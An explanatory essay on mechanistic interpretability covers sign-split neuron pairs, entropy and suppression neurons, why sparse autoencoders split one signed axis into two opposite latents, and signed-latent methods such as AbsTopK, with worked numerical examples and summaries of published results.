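Weights are a better place to start because they don't depend on how often the quantity occurs. The first step is to compute the cosine similarity between the input weights of two neurons in the same layer, and then between their output weights. When the biases are near zero, these two cosines give four simple cases.

| Input weights | Output weights | Joint effect of the two neurons |
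|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Opposite | Pass on q with its sign |
| Opposite | Same | Pass on the size of q without its sign |
| Same | Opposite | Cancel each other |
| Same | Same | Duplicate each other |

A sign-split pair that the network uses as one signed quantity belongs in the top row. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* applies a similar condition to SAE latents. Its antipodality score approaches 1 only when the encoder and decoder cosines are both close to −1.

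Before computing the cosines, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the mean of each weight vector's entries from the vector. Before each layer, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every entry therefore has no effect on later layers, but it does change the cosines.

Comparing all pairs of neurons is feasible even in fairly large models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the output weights of each neuron with the input weights of every neuron in later layers, which makes 620 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. It handles one pair of layers at a time, so only one block of cosines has to be in memory at once (38 megabytes in GPT-2 small). The same procedure would work for comparing input weights with input weights and output weights with output weights.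 The paper scores each pair by the absolute value of the cosine, but a search for opposites has to keep the sign.

Gated neurons need a different comparison because the sign of a gated neuron's output vector is arbitrary, so an output cosine of −0.9 between two of them could just as well be +0.9. The gate's sign is fixed, and SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a, so two gated neurons can split the quantity that their gates read. Their gate vectors then have a cosine near −1. The product of their w₂ cosine and their output cosine is also near −1, and it stays the same when either neuron's sign is flipped. A single gated neuron can also use both signs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes one with an activation of +2.7 on a text about positive and negative polarity and −4.5 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817".

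The second step is to check that the two neurons are rarely active together. In the normal example, each neuron is active on 50% of inputs, so two independent neurons would both be active on 25% of inputs, but these two never are. Neurons that are rarely active need more data, because two unrelated neurons that are each active on 1% of tokens are both active on only one token in 10,000. The absence of overlap is therefore weak evidence until the sample approaches a million tokens. With GELU, "active" has to mean above some positive threshold, because the inactive neuron's output is usually slightly negative rather than zero.

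Unrelated antipodal features, such as French and chess, can pass both of these steps. The third step is therefore to rebuild the signed quantity as P − cN, where c corrects for any difference in scale, and compare it with an independent measurement. In the pressure example, one could fit a line to the high-pressure inputs and check whether it also predicts the low readings. Comparing P − N with the neurons' own summed inputs would not show whether the features are related, because exactly opposite input weights guarantee a match.

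The last step is ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring what changes. A researcher should ablate each neuron alone, then both together. The results below are for a standard normal q and an output of P − N.

| Ablation | Mean output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| N set to 0 | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| P set to 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
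| N set to its mean | 0 | 0.34 |
| Both set to their means | 0 | 1.00 |

Zeroing one half leaves the other intact and shifts the mean output by 0.40. Someone who ablates only N might conclude that its function is to lower the output. Zeroing both halves cancels the shift but doubles the error, whereas the shifts from two duplicate neurons would add up. Setting N to its mean instead of zero avoids the shift but introduces an error of 0.40 on every input where q is positive and N should be zero.

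The choice also affects whether the neurons seem to interact. Setting both to zero gives a joint error equal to the sum of the single errors, but setting both to their means in the same network gives a joint error of 1.00, which exceeds the single errors' sum of 0.68.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured such interactions in 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. Across 16 prompts, the interactions were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction. This is weak evidence about split pairs, because the neurons were chosen for importance rather than opposite weights, and every pair came from two different layers.

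### Opposite filters in image networks

The clearest evidence that networks learn opposite halves comes from early image classifiers such as AlexNet, a convolutional network that slides small patterns of weights, called filters, across an image. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched each AlexNet filter with the filter in the same layer that had the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, many filters had a near-opposite partner, with dark stripes where the other had light ones. Among random filters, the lowest cosines were only slightly negative. The difference between learned and random filters faded in deeper layers.

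Shang and colleagues suspected the ReLU, because a layer that discards negative responses must learn a second filter to keep them. They therefore designed an activation function, CReLU, that outputs both halves of each response:

CReLU(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)).

They then trained a network on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers, and the opposite filters disappeared. The lowest cosines matched those of random filters. This is stronger evidence than the original observation because removing the supposed cause also removed the effect.

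Using CReLU in the first four layers also lowered the error on ImageNet from 41.8% to 39.8%. Extending it to seven or nine layers brought no further gain, as expected if deeper layers contain fewer pairs. Some of the improvement could come from the extra weights that CReLU adds to the next layer. But a version with CReLU in every layer and half as many filters still had an error of 40.9%, with half the parameters of the original network.

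One of their measurements complicates the first step of the pair test. In a network with CReLU in seven layers, they compared the outgoing weights of the positive and negative halves of each filter. The average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 across layers, so the next layer used the two halves for largely different purposes. Two neurons can therefore split a quantity without having opposite output weights. Opposite input weights indicate that the layer stores both halves. If the output weights are also opposite, that indicates the network goes on to use the halves as one signed number.

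Some recent networks split signed values by design. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) builds a network in which all of a neuron's outgoing connections have the same sign, as in many biological models. The network stores each signed value as a sign-split pair.

### Entropy neurons

In language models, the best-known opposed pair of neurons affects how confident the model is in its next token. Gurnee and colleagues found the pair in a replication of GPT-2 medium. The model applies a LayerNorm to its final residual vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token. It then converts the logits into probabilities, whose entropy is high when they are spread over many tokens and low when one token dominates.

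Neuron L23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, the last layer) had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its output vector had less direct effect on the differences between logits than any other neuron's. This was odd because training penalises large weights and should shrink useless ones. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron makes the residual vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

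Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 6, and the vector also has a component of 5 along a direction that the unembedding ignores. Its total length is √(36 + 25) ≈ 7.8. Adding 3 along the ignored direction increases the length to 10, which shrinks every logit by 22%. Subtracting 3 reduces it to 6.3, which enlarges every logit by 23%. Neither change affects the order of the tokens, but both affect their probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 2, the likelier token's probability falls from 88% to 83% in the first case and rises to 92% in the second.

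To test their proposal, Gurnee and colleagues fixed L23.945 at a range of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the number that LayerNorm divides by and raised the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They also found a neuron in the layer before, L22.2882, whose output vector has a cosine of −0.886 with that of L23.945. Raising its activation had the opposite effects, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. A replication of GPT-2 small contained a more striking pair.

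They cautioned that fixing a neuron at a chosen value does not show that the model uses it to manage uncertainty on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The example above suggests one possible reason. If the existing component along the ignored direction were −5 instead of +5, adding 3 would make the vector shorter. The neuron's effect therefore depends on both the sign of its output and what the residual stream already contains.

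Later in 2024, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested the mechanism on ordinary text in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They set each neuron's activation to its mean and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. For random neurons, the two results were similar. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and nearly all of it for some. These neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. They also found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

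One of the six, 11.2378, seems to make the model's predictions less confident. On passages that repeat, where GPT-2 becomes very confident, stopping this neuron from rising above its mean cut the entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. The experiment on repeated passages also gives some evidence against a sign split. Two neurons that split one quantity by sign should be active at different times, but 11.584 and 11.2123, which slightly lower the entropy on repeated passages, become more active there along with 11.2378.

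Neither group ran the whole pair test on L23.945 and L22.2882. Gurnee and colleagues report opposite outputs and opposite effects, but not the neurons' input weights, how often they are active together or what happens when both are ablated. Stolfo and colleagues studied only last-layer neurons, which excludes L22.2882.

Even the cosine of −0.886 is less remarkable than it looks, because both neurons may write mainly to about ten directions that the unembedding ignores. Cosines between random vectors in ten dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.32, which puts −0.886 less than three standard deviations below zero. In all 1,024 of GPT-2 medium's dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.03, and −0.886 would rule out chance.

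The two neurons are also in neighbouring layers, whose outputs often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports an average cosine of about −0.2 between the outputs of adjacent layers on the same text. The later layer may be erasing information that is no longer needed. L23.945 could be correcting L22.2882 in a similar way on the same token, and the two would then often be active together.

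Newer work supports the role of LayerNorm but leaves the question of pairs open. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrains GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. Ablating these neurons in the retrained models changes almost nothing. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looks for entropy neurons in models including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-1.5. In Llama-3-8B, entropy neurons have smaller weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them.

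They ablated the neurons as a group on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy". In Phi-1.5, ablating the group's 12 neurons made the model switch to the prompt's answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had previously given neither that answer nor the true one, compared with 0.3% for random groups. Ablating the whole group cannot show which neurons raise the entropy and which lower it.

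The ignored directions may still matter for prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that they do in Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 models. It is therefore safer to say that these directions have little direct effect on the logits than to call them unused.

### Suppression neurons and contradictory labels

Gurnee and colleagues also found many late-layer neurons that lower the logits of a set of related tokens, such as years or tokens containing an opening bracket. They identified these *suppression neurons* by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. A suppression neuron has a strong negative effect on a few tokens and almost none on the rest, while a *prediction neuron* has a strong positive effect on a few.

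Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For a neuron that suppresses years, a label based on inputs would be something like "a year comes next", and a label based on outputs would be "not a year". Both are correct, because the first describes when the neuron is active and the second describes what it does. The label "makes years less likely where a year is plausible" covers both.

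Such a neuron can still improve predictions. Suppose that earlier neurons add 5 to the logits of all years whenever a year is likely, but adding 3 would give the best predictions. A neuron that subtracts 2 in the same places corrects the excess, and it will be most active before years. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better estimate. In their GPT-2 and Pythia models, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle layer onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

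A prediction neuron and a suppression neuron for year tokens push the same logits in opposite directions, so a search based on output weights could easily mistake them for a split pair. The check for joint activity would reveal the mistake, since both are active when a year is likely. The difference between their activations is also not a signed quantity from "year" to "not a year".

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds suppression neurons in more recent models too, both in ordinary transformers and in looped ones, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of the looped models, these neurons are in the final layers, which run only once, but in Ouro they also appear in the repeated block.

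Suppression does not always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies questions about how many times a character occurs in a word. Probes can read the count from Qwen2.5-3B's activations, but the last layers suppress the correct answer. The final attention heads suppress about 9% of probability mass on average, and the final MLP layer suppresses another 8%. These figures are for whole components, so they do not show which neurons cause the suppression.

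### Neurons that oppose their own input

Opposite weights can also occur within a single neuron. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared the direction each neuron responds to with the direction it writes. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons wrote against the direction that activated them, up from half before training. Such a neuron reduces whatever activated it. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, most neurons in the later layers likewise have a negative cosine between w₂ and w_out.

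Two such neurons can nevertheless form a split pair. If one reads w and writes −w, while the other reads −w and writes w, their combined output is

−ReLU(q)w + ReLU(−q)w = −qw,

where q is the projection of the residual stream onto w. Together they reduce the quantity whether it is positive or negative.

Oh and colleagues report that in the middle layers, many pairs of neurons each read the direction the other writes, a pattern that many split pairs would produce. These mutual connections contribute about twice as much to the paper's measure as the links between each neuron's own input and output. But the measure multiplies the two connections in a pair, so it can't distinguish a split pair, whose connections are both positive, from two duplicate neurons that oppose their input, whose connections are both negative. Telling them apart requires the sign of the cosine between the two neurons'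 input weights.

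## Why a sparse autoencoder splits one axis into two latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also contain pairs of latents with opposite weights. The cause is easier to trace in SAEs than among a model's own neurons, because researchers write the SAE's training objective. Most SAEs do not allow latents to take negative values, so an SAE usually uses two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from the SAE's zero point.

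### What a non-negative code can write

An SAE first encodes an activation vector x as latents z and then rebuilds it as x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The rows of W_enc are the encoder directions, and the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and never outputs a negative number. It can be a ReLU, a JumpReLU (which keeps inputs above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero) or TopK (which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero). *AbsTopK* derives each of these functions from a different sparsity penalty, and all three penalties contain the constraint z ≥ 0.

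Suppose a network stores a quantity q along a unit vector d, so that x = qd, and q is −1, 0 or +1, each on a third of tokens. With b at zero, a latent with decoder direction d writes +d by outputting 1. To write −d, it would have to output −1, but a ReLU can't output a negative number, so the best it can do is output 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. A second latent with decoder direction −d removes this error. The two latents then output ReLU(q) and ReLU(−q), like a sign-split pair of neurons.

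A single latent can cover the whole axis if the bias moves. With b = −d, it outputs 0, 1 and 2 for the three values of q, and every reconstruction is exact. The ban on negative outputs therefore doesn't force a split by itself. A latent can only measure distance in one direction from the bias, but where the bias sits depends on the sparsity penalty. The usual L1 penalty, which applies to the sum of the latents' outputs, is lower for the pair here because the pair outputs 2/3 in total on average and the single latent outputs 1.

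### When one latent is enough

Dorrell derives the general rule for one-dimensional data, where each token has a single value x. Training minimises the average of

(x̂ − x)² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is small, each token's penalty is proportional to |x − b|, the distance that some latent has to cover, which is why the best b is the median. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value, the median is that value. All other tokens then lie above it, and one latent covers them. The same holds in mirror image if more than half share the highest value. In other cases, tokens lie on both sides of the median, and the optimum needs two latents with opposite decoder directions.

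The table applies this rule to two quantities that are never negative, each measured on ten tokens.

| | Zero on 60% of tokens | Zero on 40% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Average distance from b = 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Average distance from b = 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Median | 0 | 2 |
| Latents needed | 1 | 2 |

The best b is 0 for the quantity that is zero on 60% of tokens. One latent outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the tokens where the quantity is present and 0 elsewhere, so a label based on its top passages would be accurate.

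For the quantity that is zero on 40% of tokens, the best b is 2. One latent outputs 1 to 4 for the values 3 to 6. The other outputs 2 on the four tokens where the quantity is zero, and neither is active where it equals 2. The quantity is never negative, but it still gets an antipodal pair, and one of the two latents is active only where the quantity is absent. The passages that activate that latent may have nothing else in common, as with the negative values that subtracting the mean creates.

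The 50% threshold also follows from the error that a single latent leaves. Let p be the share of tokens at the minimum. Raising the bias slightly above the minimum reduces the latent's activation on all the other tokens. Dorrell shows that the best bias is λ(1 − p)/p above the minimum, which leaves an error of that size on tokens at the minimum. A second latent reduces the loss only if some error exceeds λ. The error is 0.67λ when p = 0.6 and 1.5λ when p = 0.4, so a second latent reduces the loss only in the latter case. The threshold shifts slightly when λ is large.

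Dorrell proves that two latents are always enough for one-dimensional data, even if the data include a cluster of unusually high values. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two became active. Other solutions are equally good, because the tokens can be divided among several latents that point the same way without increasing the loss. The theory therefore predicts two directions but doesn't guarantee exactly two latents. In two dimensions, Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and it used four latents, one for each arm.

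The median rule assumes an L1 penalty, which many recent SAEs do not use. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of how large their outputs are. In the 40% example, six of the ten tokens activate a latent when b = 0 and eight do when b = 2, so an L0 penalty would favor one latent, where the L1 penalty favors two. Under an L0 penalty, the best b lies where values are most concentrated, which need not be the median. A quantity with a bell-shaped distribution should still get a pair, since its most common values are in the middle. Dorrell acknowledges that the theory does not cover specific encoder designs.

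### Opposite pairs among dense latents

In trained SAEs, opposite pairs are most common among *dense* latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied these latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, and in TopK SAEs that they trained themselves. They gave each latent i an antipodality score,

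s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j),

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. For example, if a latent's best partner has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.96, the score is 0.91. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none.

The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

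*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that most dense latents have an opposite partner that is never active on the same token. An older explanation treated opposite pairs as a training failure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the ten densest latents of a GPT-2 small SAE often include two with a decoder cosine near −1, and that the less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. It conjectures that this latent cancels spurious activations of its partner. Cancelling requires both latents to be active on the same token, so the conjecture can't explain the pairs in the workshop paper, though it may still hold for some of the earlier ones.

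The GPT-2 SAEs also contain a likely example of Dorrell's rule. Their two densest latents track token position. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active later in the context, while the other is active on about 35% and becomes more active earlier. Position is never negative, and only one token in each context is at the minimum, so the rule predicts one latent for "late" and another for "early". However, these are TopK SAEs, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* doesn't give a cosine for this pair.

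Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original, while the comparison SAE still had many.

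This result rules out the idea that SAE training produces dense latents from any activations, but it doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to a single dense variable. A subspace containing many overlapping sparse features could also produce dense latents, and removing it would have the same effect. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. The experiment also doesn't show why the latents come in pairs, because it removes both members of each pair at once.

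### A pair that tracks entropy

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. One group reads mainly from directions that have little effect on the output of the model's unembedding. The researchers measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the last ten of these directions. In layer 25, this share was above 0.2 for only 0.4% of latents. Three-quarters of those latents were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

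They then removed each such latent's decoder direction from the model's residual stream and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. They tested only one latent from each pair, because both lie on the same line. Removing the direction of latent 14325, whose partner is 13748, had by far the largest effect and lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they held the final normalisation step's divisor fixed, which suggests the same mechanism as in entropy neurons. The combined activation of the two latents also correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

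This is good evidence that the model uses the axis, because the intervention changed the model's residual stream and not just the SAE's reconstruction. The intervention also removed both signs at once, whereas setting latent 14325 to zero in the SAE would have had no effect on tokens where only latent 13748 was active.

### Pairs whose meaning changes with the text

Some pairs in the middle layers are active on long runs of tokens, and the active member often switches when the text changes topic. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 is active on facts about casinos, and its partner, 2009, on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Both ends of this direction take on new meanings in each text, whereas a reversing direction swaps the same two meanings between contexts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction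 may work like a register that stores which of the text's topics is current.

They tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases in each passage that activated either latent in a pair. The model then continued the passage without steering, with steering towards one latent, and with steering towards the other. Before adding the steering vector, they removed the residual stream's existing component along the pair's directions. The vector's size was twice the latent's earlier activation in that passage. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked it as unclear.

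When steering changed the judgement, the change matched the steering direction 76.5% of the time for latents 14906 and 14599 in layer 12, and 81.5% of the time for latents 15275 and 11449 in layer 13. If steering had only random effects, about half of the changes would match. For the 11 pairs that Sun and colleagues list, the judge's decision about which latent the continuations resembled was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared them with phrases from the same text, but in 53% to 80% of cases when the phrases came from other texts.

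The match rates are better evidence than the unclear judgements. A continuation tends to share a topic with the passage before it, so it will resemble phrases from that passage more than phrases from elsewhere, whether or not the steering works. But the match rates are also compatible with a fixed, abstract meaning, such as "main subject" at one end and "surrounding details" at the other. Sun and colleagues concede that they can't easily rule this out.

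Automatic labels for these latents depend heavily on which examples the labelling model receives. Given five examples from a single text, it described latent 7541 as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", which is wrong for almost every other text. With examples from different texts, it gave descriptions such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", which is so vague that it could describe thousands of latents.

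### What comes from the network and what from the SAE

There is fairly strong evidence that the network contains a dense signal. Removing the dense subspace prevents most dense latents from forming, and removing the entropy pair's direction changes the model's predictions. Another pair lies largely along the direction in which the residual stream varies most, whatever the SAE's size or sparsity. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, links dense latents more generally to the main directions of variance. However, Sun and colleagues found a close match only for the direction of greatest variance.

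The split into two latents, by contrast, comes from the SAE's objective. The network stores the axis as a single signed number in the residual stream. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take either sign, as expected if the nonnegativity constraint causes them. The constraint also explains why none of the dense latents in Dorrell's account are active on more than half of tokens, since each covers only one side of the median. But Sun and colleagues cite other studies with latents active on more than half of tokens, which the L1 theory does not allow, so this prediction doesn't hold for every SAE.

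The training objective also affects whether dense latents appear. Smith and colleagues point out that an L0 penalty depends only on the average number of latents active per token, so one latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 40 latents that are each active on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency and trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Dense latents almost vanished, with only a modest loss of reconstruction quality. But they warn that the new penalty may have divided each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, so an SAE without dense latents is not evidence that the network has no dense signals.

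The SAE may even determine which axes appear. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. If the network had a few separate dense variables, each on its own line like the arms of Dorrell's cross, SAEs with different seeds should find the same latents. But if several dense variables change at the same time, many sets of axes can describe the subspace about equally well. Sun and colleagues also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's true variables. A matched pair is therefore better evidence that variation along its line matters than that the line represents one variable.

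The problem affects rare latents as well as dense ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different seeds. The latents that almost never recurred across seeds were active on about 0.18% of tokens on average, but together they spanned a subspace that did recur. In a synthetic test where the true features were known, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

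The theory predicts one kind of pair that seems to be missing from the data. Suppose a quantity is 0 on 90% of tokens, −2 on 5% and +2 on 5%. Its median is 0, so it should get two opposite latents, each active on 5% of tokens. But antipodality scores fall as latents become rarer, which suggests that rare latents seldom have exact opposites, whether or not the two ends would be related in meaning. Few sparse quantities in these models may use both signs of a direction, or SAEs may often learn a latent for only one end. These explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

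### Errors from reading one half

When an SAE splits an axis into two latents, each latent gets its own label. In layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latent 15089 is active on words that carry much of the meaning, while its partner, 13092, is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Researchers can use the SAE's weights alone to compute each latent's antipodality score and find which latents to read together, but the score doesn't provide a joint label. As the 40% example shows, the partner of a latent for some concept may represent only the concept's absence.

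Splitting one axis into two latents also inflates feature counts, though perhaps only slightly. Based on Sun and colleagues' figures, the layer 25 SAE has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384. Even if all of them were in pairs, merging the pairs would reduce the number of latents by only 0.3%. But each dense latent is active on at least 10% of tokens, so an average token activates ten or more of them. Dense latents therefore make up a much larger share of the active latents a researcher sees on an average token than of the dictionary.

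Comparisons between SAEs can make the split look like a discovery of separate features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions. Activation similarity is the average product of two latents' activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. Two halves that are never active together score −1 on decoder similarity and 0 on activation similarity, the lowest possible values. Their causal similarity is also 0, because removing an inactive latent doesn't change the output.

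Suppose one SAE covers the 40% quantity with a single latent, using b = 0, and another uses the pair. The single latent has an activation similarity of 0.94 with the upper half and 0 with the lower half. A researcher would conclude that the second SAE had found a feature that the first one missed, although both encode the same information. Removing duplicates doesn't help if only latents with a high positive cosine count as duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled latents from several SAEs and treated two as the same if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7, which keeps both halves of a pair. Using the absolute value of the cosine would merge the halves, but it would also merge unrelated features that point in opposite directions.

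Values near the bias can disappear from both latents. In Dorrell's solution, a latent outputs the value's distance from b, reduced by λ, or 0 if the distance is less than λ. With b = 2 and λ = 0.5 in the 40% example, any value between 1.5 and 2.5 activates neither latent, and the SAE rebuilds all of them as 2. JumpReLU thresholds leave a similar gap. TopK can also set a weakly active latent to 0 because other latents are stronger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that this happens to the two position latents, which look as though they would otherwise be active more often. So if neither latent is active, the quantity may be anywhere within the gap. When Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track position, they avoided the problem by projecting the residual stream onto each decoder direction, which gives a signed value on every token.

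Interventions on one latent can fail for the same reason. Suppose the upper latent is at 0 and the lower latent is at 3, so the value on the axis is −3. Setting the upper latent to zero changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the quantity on this token. Setting the upper latent to 4 gives 4 − 3 = +1 instead of the intended +4. Reaching +4 also requires setting the lower latent to zero, and even then the SAE's reconstruction error may contain some of the quantity. Removing the pair's whole subspace from the residual stream before adding the new value, as Sun and colleagues did in their steering experiment, avoids both problems.

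## Deciding whether to merge opposite latents into one signed latent

A single *signed latent* can represent a whole axis, with positive values for one end and negative values for the other. This eliminates the errors that come from reading only half of a pair. Researchers can train an SAE with signed latents from the start or merge pairs of opposite latents in an ordinary SAE afterwards. Both methods risk joining unrelated features that happen to point in opposite directions.

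### AbsTopK

AbsTopK, which Zhu, Khalili and Zhu presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, changes the selection rule of a TopK SAE. Instead of the k largest entries of the encoder's output, it keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. Suppose that k = 2 and the encoder outputs

(3, −4.5, 1.2, 0.4, −2).

TopK turns this into (3, 0, 1.2, 0, 0), and AbsTopK turns it into (3, −4.5, 0, 0, 0). If the five decoder directions are perpendicular and the original numbers are the true amounts of each, the squared error is 24.4 for TopK and 5.6 for AbsTopK.

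This example overstates AbsTopK's advantage, because a trained TopK SAE might well have another latent pointing opposite to the second one. That latent would output 4.5, TopK would select it, and the two SAEs would have equal errors. Signed latents therefore reduce the number of latents the dictionary needs, but not the number active at once. With the same number of latents, an AbsTopK SAE can cover twice as many directions as a TopK SAE, although the directions have to come in opposite pairs.

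In *AbsTopK*, Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, AbsTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and k was about a tenth of the layer's dimensions (256 for Qwen3-4B). AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error.

They then compared the SAEs on seven tasks, six of them from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. On those six tasks, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons across the eight layers, tied in one and lost in seven. Its most consistent advantage was in spurious correlation removal, where it scored highest on all eight layers. In one version of this task, a classifier is trained to recognise professions from biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. Researchers then set selected latents to zero and measure how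 much this reduces the classifier's reliance on gender.

The remaining task was to steer a model to behave more safely without making it less capable. HarmBench measures how the model responds to harmful requests (higher is safer here), and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The results below are for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B.

| Steering method | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 77.3 |
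| JumpReLU SAE | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 |
| Difference of means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

The comparison with difference of means matters because that method needs labelled examples and had beaten SAEs at steering in earlier work. But this layer is the most favourable to AbsTopK of the four tested. On the other three, difference of means scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench, while AbsTopK matched or slightly beat it on MMLU. The table gives no margins of error, so gaps this small may be noise.

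*AbsTopK* presents latent 15741 as evidence that a signed latent can capture opposites. The latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. One chosen example can't show how common such latents are. The two words also never occur on the same token, which would tend to push their directions apart regardless of what the words mean.

### Two independent tests of AbsTopK

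Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, did not reproduce AbsTopK's gain in reconstruction. They trained TopK and AbsTopK SAEs with the same recipe, 4,096 latents and k = 40, on activations from Pythia-160M and from the image model DINOv2. AbsTopK had the higher reconstruction error on both models (0.177 against 0.166 for Pythia, and 0.235 against 0.217 for DINOv2). On Pythia, it also did worse at spurious correlation removal, scoring 0.330 against 0.381. They note that this task may favour TopK because the task involves setting latents to zero, and zero has a clear meaning (the concept is absent) only for a one-sided latent.

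On artificial data, AbsTopK cut the error from 0.447 to 0.318. But the features in those data took positive and negative values equally often, so they all suited a signed latent. The opposite result on real activations suggests that many real features don't use both signs.

Signed selection may make one-sided features harder to encode. A TopK latent for French text can have a strongly negative encoder output on English text without affecting the reconstruction, because TopK never selects it. AbsTopK might select it and add the opposite of the French direction to the reconstruction, so the encoder has to keep the latent's output near zero on English text.

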